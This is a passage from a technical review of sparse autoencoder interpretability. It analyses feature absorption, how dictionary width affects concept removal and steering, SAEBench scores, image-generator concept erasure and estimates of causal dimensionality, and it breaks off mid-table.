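- The probe classified it correctly, but none of the main latents fired.
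- Zeroing some other latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter the most, by at least 1.0 more than zeroing the next latent did.
- That latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. It rose as SAEs became wider and as L0 fell. The highest mean rates were about 0.35, according to Shi and colleagues. At that rate, deleting a letter's main latents would leave roughly one word in three unaffected. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in the SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B (ReLU and TopK) and Qwen2 0.5B (ReLU).

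The measure probably undercounts, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. But its thresholds were set by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that the study doesn't estimate false positives. The measure also stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the activation at the original word has little effect.

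Instead of the deletion test, SAEBench requires the absorbing latent to supply at least 40 per cent of the activation's component along the probe direction. This test works at any layer. Using it, Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents in every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries.

They also corrected their December 2024 report that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. After they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption, and in March 2025 they attributed the earlier low scores to a high percentage of dead latents. They based this explanation on inspecting the SAEs, not on a controlled experiment, but it fits the mechanism, since a dead latent cannot absorb anything. A low absorption score is therefore a good sign only if most of the latents are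 alive.

Later measurements show the effects of width and L0 most clearly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 SAEBench SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 tokens made up of English letters. The table shows four of their TopK SAEs. "Child latents" are latents, other than a letter's main latents, for which at least half of the tokens belong to that letter.

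| Width | L0 | Absorbed tokens | Main latent fires when a child latent fires | Precision of main latent | F1 of main latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 4% | 65% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 65,000 | 40 | 41% | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 65,000 | 160 | 3% | 91% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0% | 99% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 40, making the dictionary 16 times wider raised the share of absorbed tokens from 4 to 41 per cent. Raising L0 in the wide SAE nearly eliminated absorption but made the main latents much less specific. At an L0 of 640, the main latent for a letter fired on at least half the tokens beginning with each of about nine different letters. Deleting it would miss few words that begin with the target letter but would also alter words that begin with other letters, so raising L0 improves completeness but worsens isolation.

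The two studies disagree about ReLU SAEs. Zhang and colleagues found absorption rates of at most 7.8 per cent in them, compared with an average across letters of 22 to 32 per cent in the widest TopK SAEs at an L0 of 20 to 40. Both studies used the same thresholds for the absorbing latent but chose the main latents differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, Zhang and colleagues' main latents fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of a letter's tokens. The missed tokens did not count as absorbed because no other latent took them over. But a latent that misses most of a letter's tokens is no more useful for deleting the letter than one that has lost them to absorption.

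The share of tokens that the main latents miss is a poor measure of absorption. Across the SAEs, its correlation with the absorption rate was only 0.15, compared with 0.95 for the share of tokens that the main latents missed but another latent captured. Many of the other misses were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs, whose first letter the model itself represents weakly.

All these measurements concern spelling. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested a wider range of latents in a Gemma Scope SAE that has about a million. For each latent, they asked a language model to write ten new texts similar to those that activate it, then counted how many of the new texts did so. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Human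 raters judged 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83 per cent of real examples, so poor generated texts do not explain the failures.

Tian and colleagues also found that this sensitivity fell on average as width increased, in Gemma Scope SAEs with between 65,000 and a million latents and across seven SAE designs. Absorption is one possible cause, but the test does not identify the cause of a particular failure. The comparison also excludes latents that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the text was shortened, which removed 51 per cent of latents at the smallest of these Gemma Scope widths and 79 per cent at the largest.

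### Exceptions or overlapping concepts

The account so far assumes that the SAE has a latent for "starts with S", with some exceptions. Zhang and colleagues question this using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that arranges sets according to which ones contain others. They treat each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires, and represent each letter by the smallest such set that includes at least 70 per cent of the tokens starting with that letter.

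Across 36 SAEs and 26 letters, these sets closely matched the letter in only 5 per cent of SAE-letter pairs. For example, the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Depending on the letter, the latents fired on 25 to 90 per cent of tokens with the letter second but not first, and on 3 to 27 per cent of tokens with it in neither position. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latents represent something closer to "this letter near the start".

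In the TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that begin with S. On 306 of them, a latent for the fragment "st" fired instead. That latent also fires on "estanding", which does not begin with S, so "st" is not a special case of "starts with S" for this SAE. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe absorption as an overlap between two of the model's own concepts. They say people mistake the two for a parent and child by comparing both latents with the alphabet.

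Part of their evidence fits either account. They report that 99.99 per cent of absorbing latents neither contain the parent latent's set of tokens nor lie inside it. But in absorption the parent latent does not fire when the child latent does, so the child's set could hardly lie inside the parent's. Stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire do not begin with the letter. The proof with f₁ and f₂ assumes that the child never appears without its parent, which is badly wrong for these latents. The "st" example also comes from an SAE with little absorption. However, the "short" latent in Chanin and colleagues' study fires on variants of one word, which fits the parent-and-child account well. Both kinds of exception probably occur.

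The encoder weights give a further test. In the proof, the parent and child encoder directions are f₁ − δf₂ and f₂, with a cosine similarity of −0.71 when δ = 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder directions of parent and child latents are nearly orthogonal. This is only weak evidence against the proof, because a letter has many children. If the parent's encoder direction subtracts N orthogonal child features, its cosine similarity with each child is −1/√(1 + N). Zhang and colleagues found that each absorbing latent typically accounts for about 1 per cent of the parent's misses and that together they account for 50 to 71 per cent, which suggests around 60 absorbing latents for a letter and an expected similarity of only −0.13.

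In TopK SAEs, the parent latent often fails to fire for a different reason: the encoder detects the letter, but k other latents have higher values. With k = 20, the parent's value before the top k were selected was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of the tokens where only a child latent fired, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. A slightly larger k would not have helped in most cases, because the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900 at k = 80 and above. Someone who only wanted to detect the letter could read the parent's value before the selection. This does not help with removal, because a latent outside the top k adds nothing to the reconstruction that could be deleted.

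If absorbing latents also fire on tokens that don't start with the letter, completing a removal has more side effects. Deleting the S latent already affects words whose second letter is S. Deleting the "st" latent as well would reach the 306 missed tokens, but it would also change "estanding" and every other token it fires on.

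## Experiments that vary the dictionary size

Narrow dictionaries merge concepts, so adding latents should make removal cleaner. But splitting and absorption could make removal less clean as the dictionary grows, at least for an operator who deletes only a few latents. Comparing SAEs of several widths on the same task can show which effect is larger.

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of dictionary sizes. *ELROND* and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) vary the dictionary size for image generators. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) does so for networks that outline tumours in brain scans, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) does so on artificial data. Of these, only SAEBench measures how well zero ablation removes concepts at more than one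 dictionary size.

| Study | Network | Widths | Active latents | Effect of more width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, own SAEs | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M | 4,000 to 65,000 | about 20 to 640 | Better reconstruction, worse SCR and absorption in most designs |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma Scope SAEs | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 16,000 to 1 million | varies | Better reconstruction, worse SCR, TPP and absorption |
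| Tian, Nan and colleagues | Text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 32,768 to 524,288 | 64 | Better at telling target concepts from others |
| *ELROND* | SDXL, one concept | 2,048 to 65,536 | 32 | Most of the added latents stay unused |
| Ahmed and colleagues | SegFormer and U-Net | 16 times the activation, and factors on either side | 32 | Narrower latents, more splitting |
| Bolik and colleagues | Artificial data with 70 features | several | not fixed | Wide enough SAEs represent combined features consistently |

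### SAEBench from 4,000 to a million latents

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. For each design and width, they targeted six L0 values between 20 and 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They also scored Gemma Scope SAEs of four widths at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

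| Score | Own SAEs, 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Gemma Scope, 16,000 to 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs | Worse |
| SCR | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka SAEs | Worse |
| TPP | No separate trend reported | Worse |
| RAVEL | No trend reported | No trend reported |
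| Unlearning | No trend reported | Depends on the layer |

The two columns don't form a single curve from 4,000 to a million latents because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, the two sets of SAEs differ in training text, training length and passage length.

A dictionary with a better interpretability rating does not necessarily remove concepts more cleanly. GPT-4o-mini produces the rating by describing a latent and then predicting which of 14 texts activate it. A latent for French recipes may well be easier to describe than one for French in general, so splitting a concept can raise the average rating. The test also samples only live latents, so dead latents cannot lower the score.

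The main SCR comparison deletes 20 latents and averages over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Deleting 20 latents is a much smaller intervention in a wide SAE. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires on 2 per cent of tokens in an SAE with 4,096 latents, but on only 0.12 per cent in one with 65,536. Deleting 20 average latents would therefore remove, on average, 0.39 of the 80 active latents on a token in the narrow SAE and 0.02 in the wide one. The latents that SCR selects are not average, but the wide SAE could still score lower just because the deletion removes less of each activation.

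Karvonen and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it. They varied the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500, and the non-hierarchical designs still tended to get worse as the SAE grew from 16,000 to 65,000 latents. But each comparison deleted the same number of latents from both SAEs, so the share deleted from the wider SAE was always a quarter as large. A direct test would compare deleting 20 latents from the narrower SAE with deleting 80 from the wider one.

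An earlier comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, from December 2024, came closer to such a test. With a small fixed number of deletions, narrower TopK SAEs were clearly better at low L0. When the comparison used each SAE's best result from 10, 50, 100 or 500 deletions, the wider SAEs had no clear advantage. A wide dictionary may therefore need more deletions to reach a similar result. That is a smaller problem than being unable to reach it, but it matters when a person has to inspect every latent before deleting it.

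Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the decline. Their main evidence is that the Matryoshka design's SCR score generally rose with width. This design uses nested dictionaries to learn general and specific latents together. If a different training method can reverse the trend, a large number of latents alone cannot cause the decline.

The standard ReLU design fits this account less well. Karvonen and colleagues' breakdown by number of deletions shows that ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although the paper calls Matryoshka the only design whose disentanglement improves with scale. The ReLU SAEs started from the lowest scores of any design, and their absorption got worse as their SCR improved. Absorption therefore cannot be the only thing that determines how SCR changes with width. The narrower ReLU SAEs may have merged more of the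 tested concepts, which would have given them more to gain from extra latents.

The results for Pythia-160M also limit how far the finding generalises. SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption results followed substantially different patterns on this model, and Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the small model's weaker representations of professions, spelling and similar concepts. That is plausible, since an SAE cannot isolate a concept that the model barely represents, but the remaining evidence on width comes from two models in the same family.

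### How much rests on SCR and TPP

In a 2026 audit, Chanin advised against using SCR and TPP, the two scores that most directly support the claim that increasing width makes concept removal worse. The audit does not show that the claim is false. The 35 trained SAEs that Chanin compared with known features all had 4,096 latents, so the audit did not test whether the scores can rank SAEs of different widths.

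Deleting a fixed number of latents could bias a width comparison in either direction. Suppose a narrow SAE represents gender with 2 latents and a wide one with 20. Deleting 20 latents from each removes 18 unnecessarily from the narrow SAE and none from the wide one, so the test favours the wide SAE. If the wide SAE still scores lower, the evidence against it is stronger. But if the wide SAE has a single clean latent for gender and the narrow one has several mixed latents, the test penalises the wide SAE even though its dictionary is better. Correcting for the bias would require knowing how many latents represent the concept at each width, which is part of what the experiment is meant to measure.

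In the audit, SCR tracked quality at 10 deletions but not at 100, so the choice of 20 deletions adds to the uncertainty.

RAVEL's disentanglement score did better in the audit, but it cannot support the conclusion on its own. Karvonen and colleagues report that RAVEL scores generally rise with L0 and that Matryoshka SAEs do best with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40 to 200. They describe no trend with dictionary size. The score varies so little between runs that even a small trend should be detectable.

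A flat trend in RAVEL would not contradict a fall in SCR. RAVEL sets no fixed limit on the number of latents, such as 20, so a concept spread over many latents need not lower the score. Comparing RAVEL scores across dictionary sizes would also have a confound. RAVEL's procedure learns one on-off choice per latent, so it has 16 times as many choices to learn at 65,536 latents as at 4,096, from the same number of examples. When Karvonen and colleagues added trainable parameters for their supervised comparison method, they extended its training from 2 passes through the examples to 10. The procedure might need a similar extension to reach a wide SAE's best score.

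The unlearning score adds little evidence about the effect of dictionary size because it depends so heavily on the layer. Gemma 2 2B also answered too few questions correctly on most existing unlearning tests, so only the test on dangerous biology was usable.

The best evidence that does not depend on SCR or TPP comes from the first-letter task. Absorption rose steeply with width at a fixed L0, and swapping letters worked better in the narrower SAEs. These results are good evidence that deleting a letter's main latents leaves more exceptions in a wider SAE of a standard design. The evidence is weaker for professions, product categories and gender, because it relies on SCR and TPP, the two scores that failed the audit.

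### Training length and L0

In both SAEBench comparisons, the wider SAEs had less training per latent. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires about 9.8 million times over 500 million tokens in an SAE with 4,096 latents, but 0.6 million times in one with 65,536. Gemma Scope's widest SAEs were trained on more data, but not enough to offset their width, so their average latent also fired a sixteenth as many times as the average latent in the narrowest.

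Undertraining is probably not the main cause of the decline. Karvonen and colleagues scored their SAEs with 16,000 latents at several points in training and found that most of the improvement in many scores came within the first 50 million tokens. By then, at an L0 of 80, the average latent had fired about 0.24 million times, fewer than the average latent in the fully trained SAE with 65,536 latents. However, rare latents fire much less often than average, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training.

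Karvonen and colleagues note that absorption also increases with training time. In Gemma Scope, the widest SAEs were trained the longest, so width and training time could both have contributed to their higher absorption. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained themselves are better evidence for an effect of width because they were all trained on the same amount of text.

L0 is another confound. In designs that use a sparsity penalty, researchers can set the penalty but not the resulting L0, and Karvonen and colleagues did not always reach their target L0. If the wider SAEs ended up with a lower L0, that alone would increase their absorption. TopK SAEs avoid this problem.

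Even a comparison at equal L0 can favour the narrow SAE, because the right L0 rises with width. The width comparison in SAEBench averages over L0 values from 40 to 200, which are below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of the right L0 for the same layer and may be too low for the wide SAEs in particular. Part of their decline could come from latents mixing features because too few can be active at once, and a higher L0 might reduce it.

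### Better detection in an image generator

Tian, Nan and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They wanted to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public image generator, from drawing particular celebrities, artistic styles or explicit scenes. The generator first turns a prompt into a set of vectors with a text encoder, and a second network draws the picture from them. Their method, Interpret then Deactivate (ItD), applies a TopK SAE inside the text encoder:

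1. Find the latents that fire most strongly on the name of the target.
2. Discard any that are also among the strongest latents for concepts that should stay.
3. Multiply the remaining latents by a negative number. A factor of −2 was enough for celebrities and artistic styles, and −4 for nudity.
4. Decode, and measure the squared difference between the edited vectors and the originals.
5. If the difference is below a threshold, treat the prompt as harmless and use the original vectors. Otherwise, use the edited ones.

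With 524,288 latents, ItD removed 50 celebrities at once. A face-recognition program identified none of them in the new images, and its accuracy on 100 other celebrities was 89 per cent, the same as with the original generator. Nudity was harder to remove. Prompts designed to get around the edit still produced explicit images in 12.6 per cent of cases.

Tian, Nan and colleagues then varied the SAE's width from 32,768 to 524,288 latents, or about 43 to 683 times the dimension of the text encoder's activations. In the narrower SAEs, latents fired on a larger share of tokens, and the squared difference separated target prompts from other prompts less well. They suggest that larger dictionaries learn finer features, which make similar concepts easier to tell apart. They compared the widths by this separation, not by how completely each one erased a face.

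A wide dictionary can work well for ItD but poorly for zero ablation. For example, suppose a prompt contains 5 units of an actor's identity, all along one direction. In a narrow dictionary, the 5 units come from latents for "film star" and "American man". Other actors need those latents too, so step 2 discards them, and ItD can neither detect nor remove the actor. In a wide dictionary, 2 of the units come from a latent that fires only for him, and the other 3 come from the shared latents.

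Setting the latent specific to him to zero removes only 2 of the 5 units. Multiplying it by −2 instead changes its contribution from 2 to −4 and the total from 5 to −1. The squared change is 36 for prompts that name him and zero for prompts that do not, so a threshold can separate the two. This one latent is enough for detection and for removal by negative scaling, although other latents carry most of the concept.

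ItD's low rate of side effects also depends on detection. For a prompt below the threshold, the generator receives the original vectors, so the edit cannot do harm. SCR and TPP have no such check, so their deletions affect every text on which the chosen latents fire.

Whether a wider dictionary helps detection also depends on how many latents the detector can use. In sparse probing with a single latent, which is also a detection test, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries did strictly worse in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, with mixed results in later layers. If five latents divide up French, any one of them misses most French text, but a detector that uses all five can catch all of it. ItD pools the specific latents of all its targets, so splitting does it little harm.

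The SAEs in the image study also had an unusually easy task. Tian, Nan and colleagues trained them on 57,000 prompts, including the names of 200 celebrities in 100 sentence templates each and 200 artists in 35 templates each. They chose the celebrities to erase and preserve, and the artists to erase, from these same names. At roughly 20 vectors per prompt, one pass through the data provides about 1.1 million vectors, or about two per latent in the widest SAE and 35 per latent in the narrowest. By comparison, Gemma Scope's widest SAE had about 15,000 training tokens per latent.

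With so little data per latent, the widest SAE may be close to having separate latents for individual names. That would be ideal for recognising those names again, but success with names is little evidence that the method would work on a concept such as deception, which has no fixed wording. Prompts collected from real users are a harder test, because the SAE for celebrities and artists was not trained on them. ItD still classified more than 95 per cent of them as harmless once the multiplier was below −2. This is evidence that ItD rarely edits unrelated prompts by mistake, but not that it would recognise a target described in unfamiliar words.

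### How much of the extra width is used

*ELROND* shows, across all the widths it tests, that the number of active latents in an SAE can grow slowly as the dictionary gets larger. The SAEs are trained on 50,000 gradients, each of which shows how to change the representation of the word "monster" to make one generated monster more like another. A latent counts as active if it was among the top 32 for at least one gradient.

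| Expansion factor | Width | Active latents | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 2 | 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 4 | 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 8 | 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 16 | 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 32 | 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

Each time the width doubled, the number of active latents grew by a factor of 1.41 to 1.49, or roughly with the square root of the width. The last step added 32,768 latents to the SAE, but the number of active latents rose by 2,705, about 8 per cent of the number added.

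The shortage of data does not fully explain the idle latents. Each of the 50,000 gradients could activate 32 latents, which allows 1.6 million activations in total, enough for every latent in the widest SAE to fire 24 times. The training method is a more likely cause. *ELROND* describes a loss that includes only reconstruction error, without the extra term that Gao and colleagues used to revive dead latents. The gradients may also vary in relatively few ways, since they all concern one word in one prompt.

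The number of live latents also depends on the concept. In SAEs with 2,048 latents trained on a faster version of the same generator, it ranged from 1,425 for "monster" to 1,880 for "car". Up to 30 per cent of the dictionary was unused even at an expansion factor of 1.

ELROND uses an expansion factor of 1 because that setting used the dictionary most efficiently. This is a sensible way to save computing power, but it does not show that a narrow dictionary isolates concepts better. The wider SAEs found thousands of additional active latents, and the comparison did not test the effect of removing them.

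In ELROND's SAEs, a 16-fold increase in width, from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, produced only about 4 times as many active latents. Other comparisons that consider only nominal width could therefore understate both the benefits and the harms of a larger dictionary.

### Choosing a width for brain scans

In Med-SegLens, Ahmed and colleagues trained SAEs on SegFormer and U-Net, two networks that mark the parts of a tumour in a brain scan. They chose the width based on whether people could interpret the latents, and settled on an expansion factor of 16 with an average of 32 active latents. Smaller factors gave broader latents that were harder to interpret, while larger ones gave latents with more specific meanings but encouraged splitting.

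Splitting was already present at the factor they chose. Each category of tissue, including edema (the swelling around a tumour), had several latents, which differed in the location, shape, size or depth of the region they responded to.

Ahmed and colleagues intervened on these latents, mainly to correct the network's mistakes. They selected 2,844 scans of adults on which SegFormer had marked edema poorly, then amplified, suppressed or zeroed the edema latents. This corrected 1,344 of the scans, or 47 per cent. Zeroing worked best when the network had both missed some edema and marked some where there was none. The result shows that the latents influence the output, but not that a factor of 16 is better for interventions than a smaller or larger one. Choosing a width by how readable its latents are could also favour the wrong width for removal, for the same reason that splitting can improve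 automated ratings.

### Whether latents survive in combination

A deletion list compiled from simple examples works on new inputs only if the same latents still fire when other concepts are present. Bolik and colleagues tested whether they do, using artificial activations built from 70 known features. They recorded which latents fired for each of two features alone, then compared the combined list with the latents that fired when both features were present.

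Suppose latents 1 and 2 fire for a dog and latent 3 fires for a park. If the SAE is consistent, a dog in a park activates all three. If it activates latents 1, 3 and 4 instead, deleting latents 1 and 2 to remove the dog would leave any information about the dog in latent 4. The overlap between the expected and actual latents, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one, is 2/4, or 0.5.

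Bolik and colleagues found that sufficiently wide SAEs came close to full consistency on the artificial data, with few expected latents missing and few unexpected ones present. Extra width therefore need not produce the combined latents, such as one for "blue square", that Leask and colleagues warned about. An SAE for 70 features would need 2,415 additional latents to give each pair its own, and latents for rare pairs are less useful to it than latents for the common combinations in natural text.

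Real language models were less consistent. Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and recorded which latents fired on the noun. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, with an SAE of about 16,000 latents. The set of active latents changed substantially more than the meaning would for a person. Some of this change may come from the model, which could represent a shovel differently after reading that it is yellow. Whatever the cause, a list of latents compiled from text that only says "shovel" may miss some that matter for "yellow shovel".

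Widening a TopK SAE cannot solve this problem completely. If k latents fire for the dog and k different ones fire for the park, the full list has 2k latents, but only k can fire when the dog and the park appear together, so the overlap cannot exceed one half.

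## Why steering gains level off

Researchers can try to strengthen an SAE's steering effect by training a wider dictionary, changing more latents at once, or making larger changes to the chosen latents. Each method tends to give diminishing returns, but for different reasons. Changing more latents cannot help if the dictionary lacks the right ones, and larger changes cannot help once they make the model incoherent.

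### Counting the latents that affect the output

In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) tested whether a wider dictionary contains more latents that affect a model's predictions. They used 200 passages of up to 512 tokens to compare Gemma Scope SAEs of all seven widths at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, choosing versions with similar L0.

Deleting a million latents one at a time would take a million runs of the model for every passage. Sarkar and Deka therefore used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the latents together from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. The score of latent i is

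$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\, f_i\right|\,\right]$$

Here fᵢ is the latent's value, 𝓛 measures how far the model's predictions have moved, and 𝔼 is an average over the text. The gradient is the rate at which 𝓛 changes with the latent, and multiplying it by the latent's value estimates the effect of setting the latent to zero. For example, a latent with a value of 4 and a gradient of 0.002 contributes 0.008.

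This estimate is exact only if 𝓛 changes at a constant rate. On 1,000 random latents, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, which runs the model again for each altered latent. The correlation was only 0.36 for zero ablation and 0.19 for replacing a latent with its average value, so the scores poorly predict the effect of deleting a latent.

Sarkar and Deka set a threshold that 2 per cent of latents passed in the narrowest SAE, then applied it to all the wider ones. They also counted the latents that fire on more than one token in 10,000.

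| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Firing latents | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Latents above the threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

The share of firing latents above the threshold fell from 2.1 to 0.6 per cent. In a separate comparison of TopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs, making the dictionary 16 times wider multiplied the number above the threshold by only 1.3 to 1.6.

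### A ceiling fitted to four points

Sarkar and Deka explain the slow growth by a limit that they call the causal dimensionality, κ. Roughly, κ is the number of independent directions in the activation that affect the output. To define it, let J(x) be the matrix of gradients of the model's outputs with respect to the activation, and let Σ be the average of JᵀJ over the text. With the eigenvalues of Σ scaled to add up to 1,

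$$\kappa = \exp\left(-\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i\right)$$

If only two directions matter, and they matter equally, κ is 2. If one of the two accounts for 90 per cent of the effect, κ is about 1.4. κ cannot exceed the dimension of the activation, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B.

Computing Σ directly would take about 2,300 backward passes for every input. Sarkar and Deka instead estimated κ by fitting a curve to the number of latents above the threshold at width m:

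$$N(m) = \kappa\,(1 - e^{-m/\tau})$$

The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens towards κ, reaching 63 per cent of κ at a width of τ. The best fit has κ ≈ 1,990 and τ ≈ 881,000. According to this fit, the widest SAE has about 70 per cent of the latents that any width could supply, and reaching 95 per cent would take an SAE with a width of about 2.6 million latents.

The table compares the fitted curve with the counts. It also includes a straight line fitted by least squares to the same four widths as the curve. Sarkar and Deka do not report this line.

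| Width | Latents counted | Fitted curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 37 | 306 |
| 32,768 | 240 | 73 | 323 |
| 65,536 | 171 | 143 | 357 |
| 131,072 | 532 | 275 | 426 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 512 | 563 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 893 | 837 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,385 | 1,385 |

The fit leaves out the three narrowest SAEs, where the count falls instead of rising. Sarkar and Deka attribute the fall to feature splitting, but they had not saved the decoder directions needed to check. At 16,384 latents, the curve predicts about a ninth of the actual count. Even at 131,072, one of the widths used in the fit, it predicts only about half.

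The straight line, which has no ceiling, fits the four widths better than the curve. Both have the same number of adjustable parameters, but the line's squared error is less than a third of the curve's. The last doubling of width nearly doubled the count, from 763 to 1,427. Four points are too few to establish either shape, but they show no sign of levelling off.

The estimate of κ is also very uncertain. One method gives a 95 per cent interval of 545 to 5,130, and another gives 0 to 4,225. Both intervals extend far above 2,304, the highest value κ can take, and below the 1,427 latents already counted. Sarkar and Deka put more trust in the ratio of κ to the activation's dimension, which was 0.77 with one type of curve and 0.86 with another. But the dimension is fixed, so the ratio has the same relative uncertainty as κ, and the first interval becomes 0.24 to 2.2.

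They also report that Gemma 2 9B has 328 causal latents, the same number as the smaller Gemma 2 2B. They acknowledge that this follows from their method, because they reset the threshold for each model to select 2 per cent of its 16,384 latents.

### What a fixed threshold misses

Splitting and rarity can both keep the count low even if the number of causal directions is unlimited. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 1,000 and moves the predictions by 1 unit each time, so its average score is 0.001. A wider SAE replaces it with ten more specific latents, each firing on one token in 10,000 and scoring 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.0005, the count drops from one to zero, although the ten latents together affect the model as much as the original did.

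This dilution affects the whole dictionary. At equal L0, the average latent in the widest SAE fires 1/64 as often as the average latent in the narrowest. Unless L0 is above 105, the average latent in the widest SAE fires on fewer than one token in 10,000, so even a count of the latents that fire misses many that are alive.

Lower thresholds should catch more of these diluted latents, and the count does grow much faster with them.

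| Threshold, relative to the original | Growth in the count from the narrowest to the widest SAE |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4 times |
| 0.3 | 12.3 times |
| 1 | 4.35 times |
| 3 | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 4.4 times |

At the lowest threshold, the number of latents that passed grew faster than the number that fired, which reverses the main result. Sarkar and Deka had decided in advance that growth should stay below tenfold for at least four of the five thresholds. It did for only three, so they report the test as failed. They suggest that the low thresholds let in noise, which may be true, but dilution would produce the same pattern. An appendix reports growth of only 4.0 to 4.7 times for thresholds between a quarter and four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth in the table.

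Much of the count also depends on how strongly and how often latents fire, regardless of what they write to the activation. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the trained decoder with random directions, the count fell from 328 to 225. In Gemma Scope SAEs without matched L0, the count reached 28,801, more than 12 times the dimension of the activation, so many latents must have shared directions.

For anyone interested in a single concept, the choice of text matters most. Sarkar and Deka took 56 latents that *Sparse Feature Circuits* had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. On sentences that test agreement, the 5 per cent of latents with the highest scores included 55 of the 56. On general text, the top 5 per cent included only 4 per cent of the 56, so a latent can be important for one concept and still have a negligible score on average text.

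The best remaining evidence for a plateau is a measure that needs no threshold, the participation ratio:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

In these SAEs, the ratio stayed near 280 as the width grew. It would be 100 if 100 latents had equal scores and the rest scored zero, so a few hundred latents seem to account for much of the total effect on general text, however wide the dictionary is.

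This does not show that wider dictionaries stop helping with steering, because Sarkar and Deka did not steer the model. A latent's score depends on how often it fires, but someone steering the model can add the latent's decoder direction to the activations on any text. A latent for a rare concept could therefore score close to zero and still steer the model well.

### Changing more latents at once

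Deleting or steering more latents usually brings smaller gains per latent, because operators start with those that seem most relevant. In Chanin's audit, the first ten deletions raised the TPP score by an average of 0.0025 each, the next 40 by 0.0017 each, and the next 450 by 0.0006 each. The score was still rising at 500 deletions, however.

An image generator gives a clearer case of a concept that survives extra deletions. Lei and Yao (*SharedSAE*, 2026) trained one dictionary of 10,240 latents on SDXL, which *ELROND* also used. The dictionary covers four blocks of the network and all 50 steps in which SDXL turns random noise into a picture. To find a concept's latents, they compared prompts that differ only in that concept and, in each block, took the ten latents whose share of total activation rose most. They then subtracted a multiple of those latents' contributions while SDXL generated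 the picture.

The edit worked well for nudity. A detector had found nudity in the original images for 139 prompts, and after the edit it found exposed body parts for only one, a bare foot. Artistic styles were much harder to remove. For cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour, raising the number of latents from 10 to 50 per block generally weakened the style but didn't fully remove it, and the result did not reliably look like an ordinary photograph. Lei and Yao show this in sample images without scoring them, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

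The design of the edit could explain part of the shortfall. The SAE keeps only 20 latents active at each position in the image, and the edit subtracts each latent in proportion to its value. At any position, at least 30 of the 50 chosen latents are therefore zero and contribute nothing. Lei and Yao also cap the size of the edit at each step. If ten latents already reach the cap, adding 40 more can change the direction of the edit but not make it larger.

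The comparison also changes how hard the edit pushes the original ten latents. With n latents, the one ranked r has a weight of (n − r + 1)/n:

| Rank of the latent | Weight with 10 latents | Weight with 50 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
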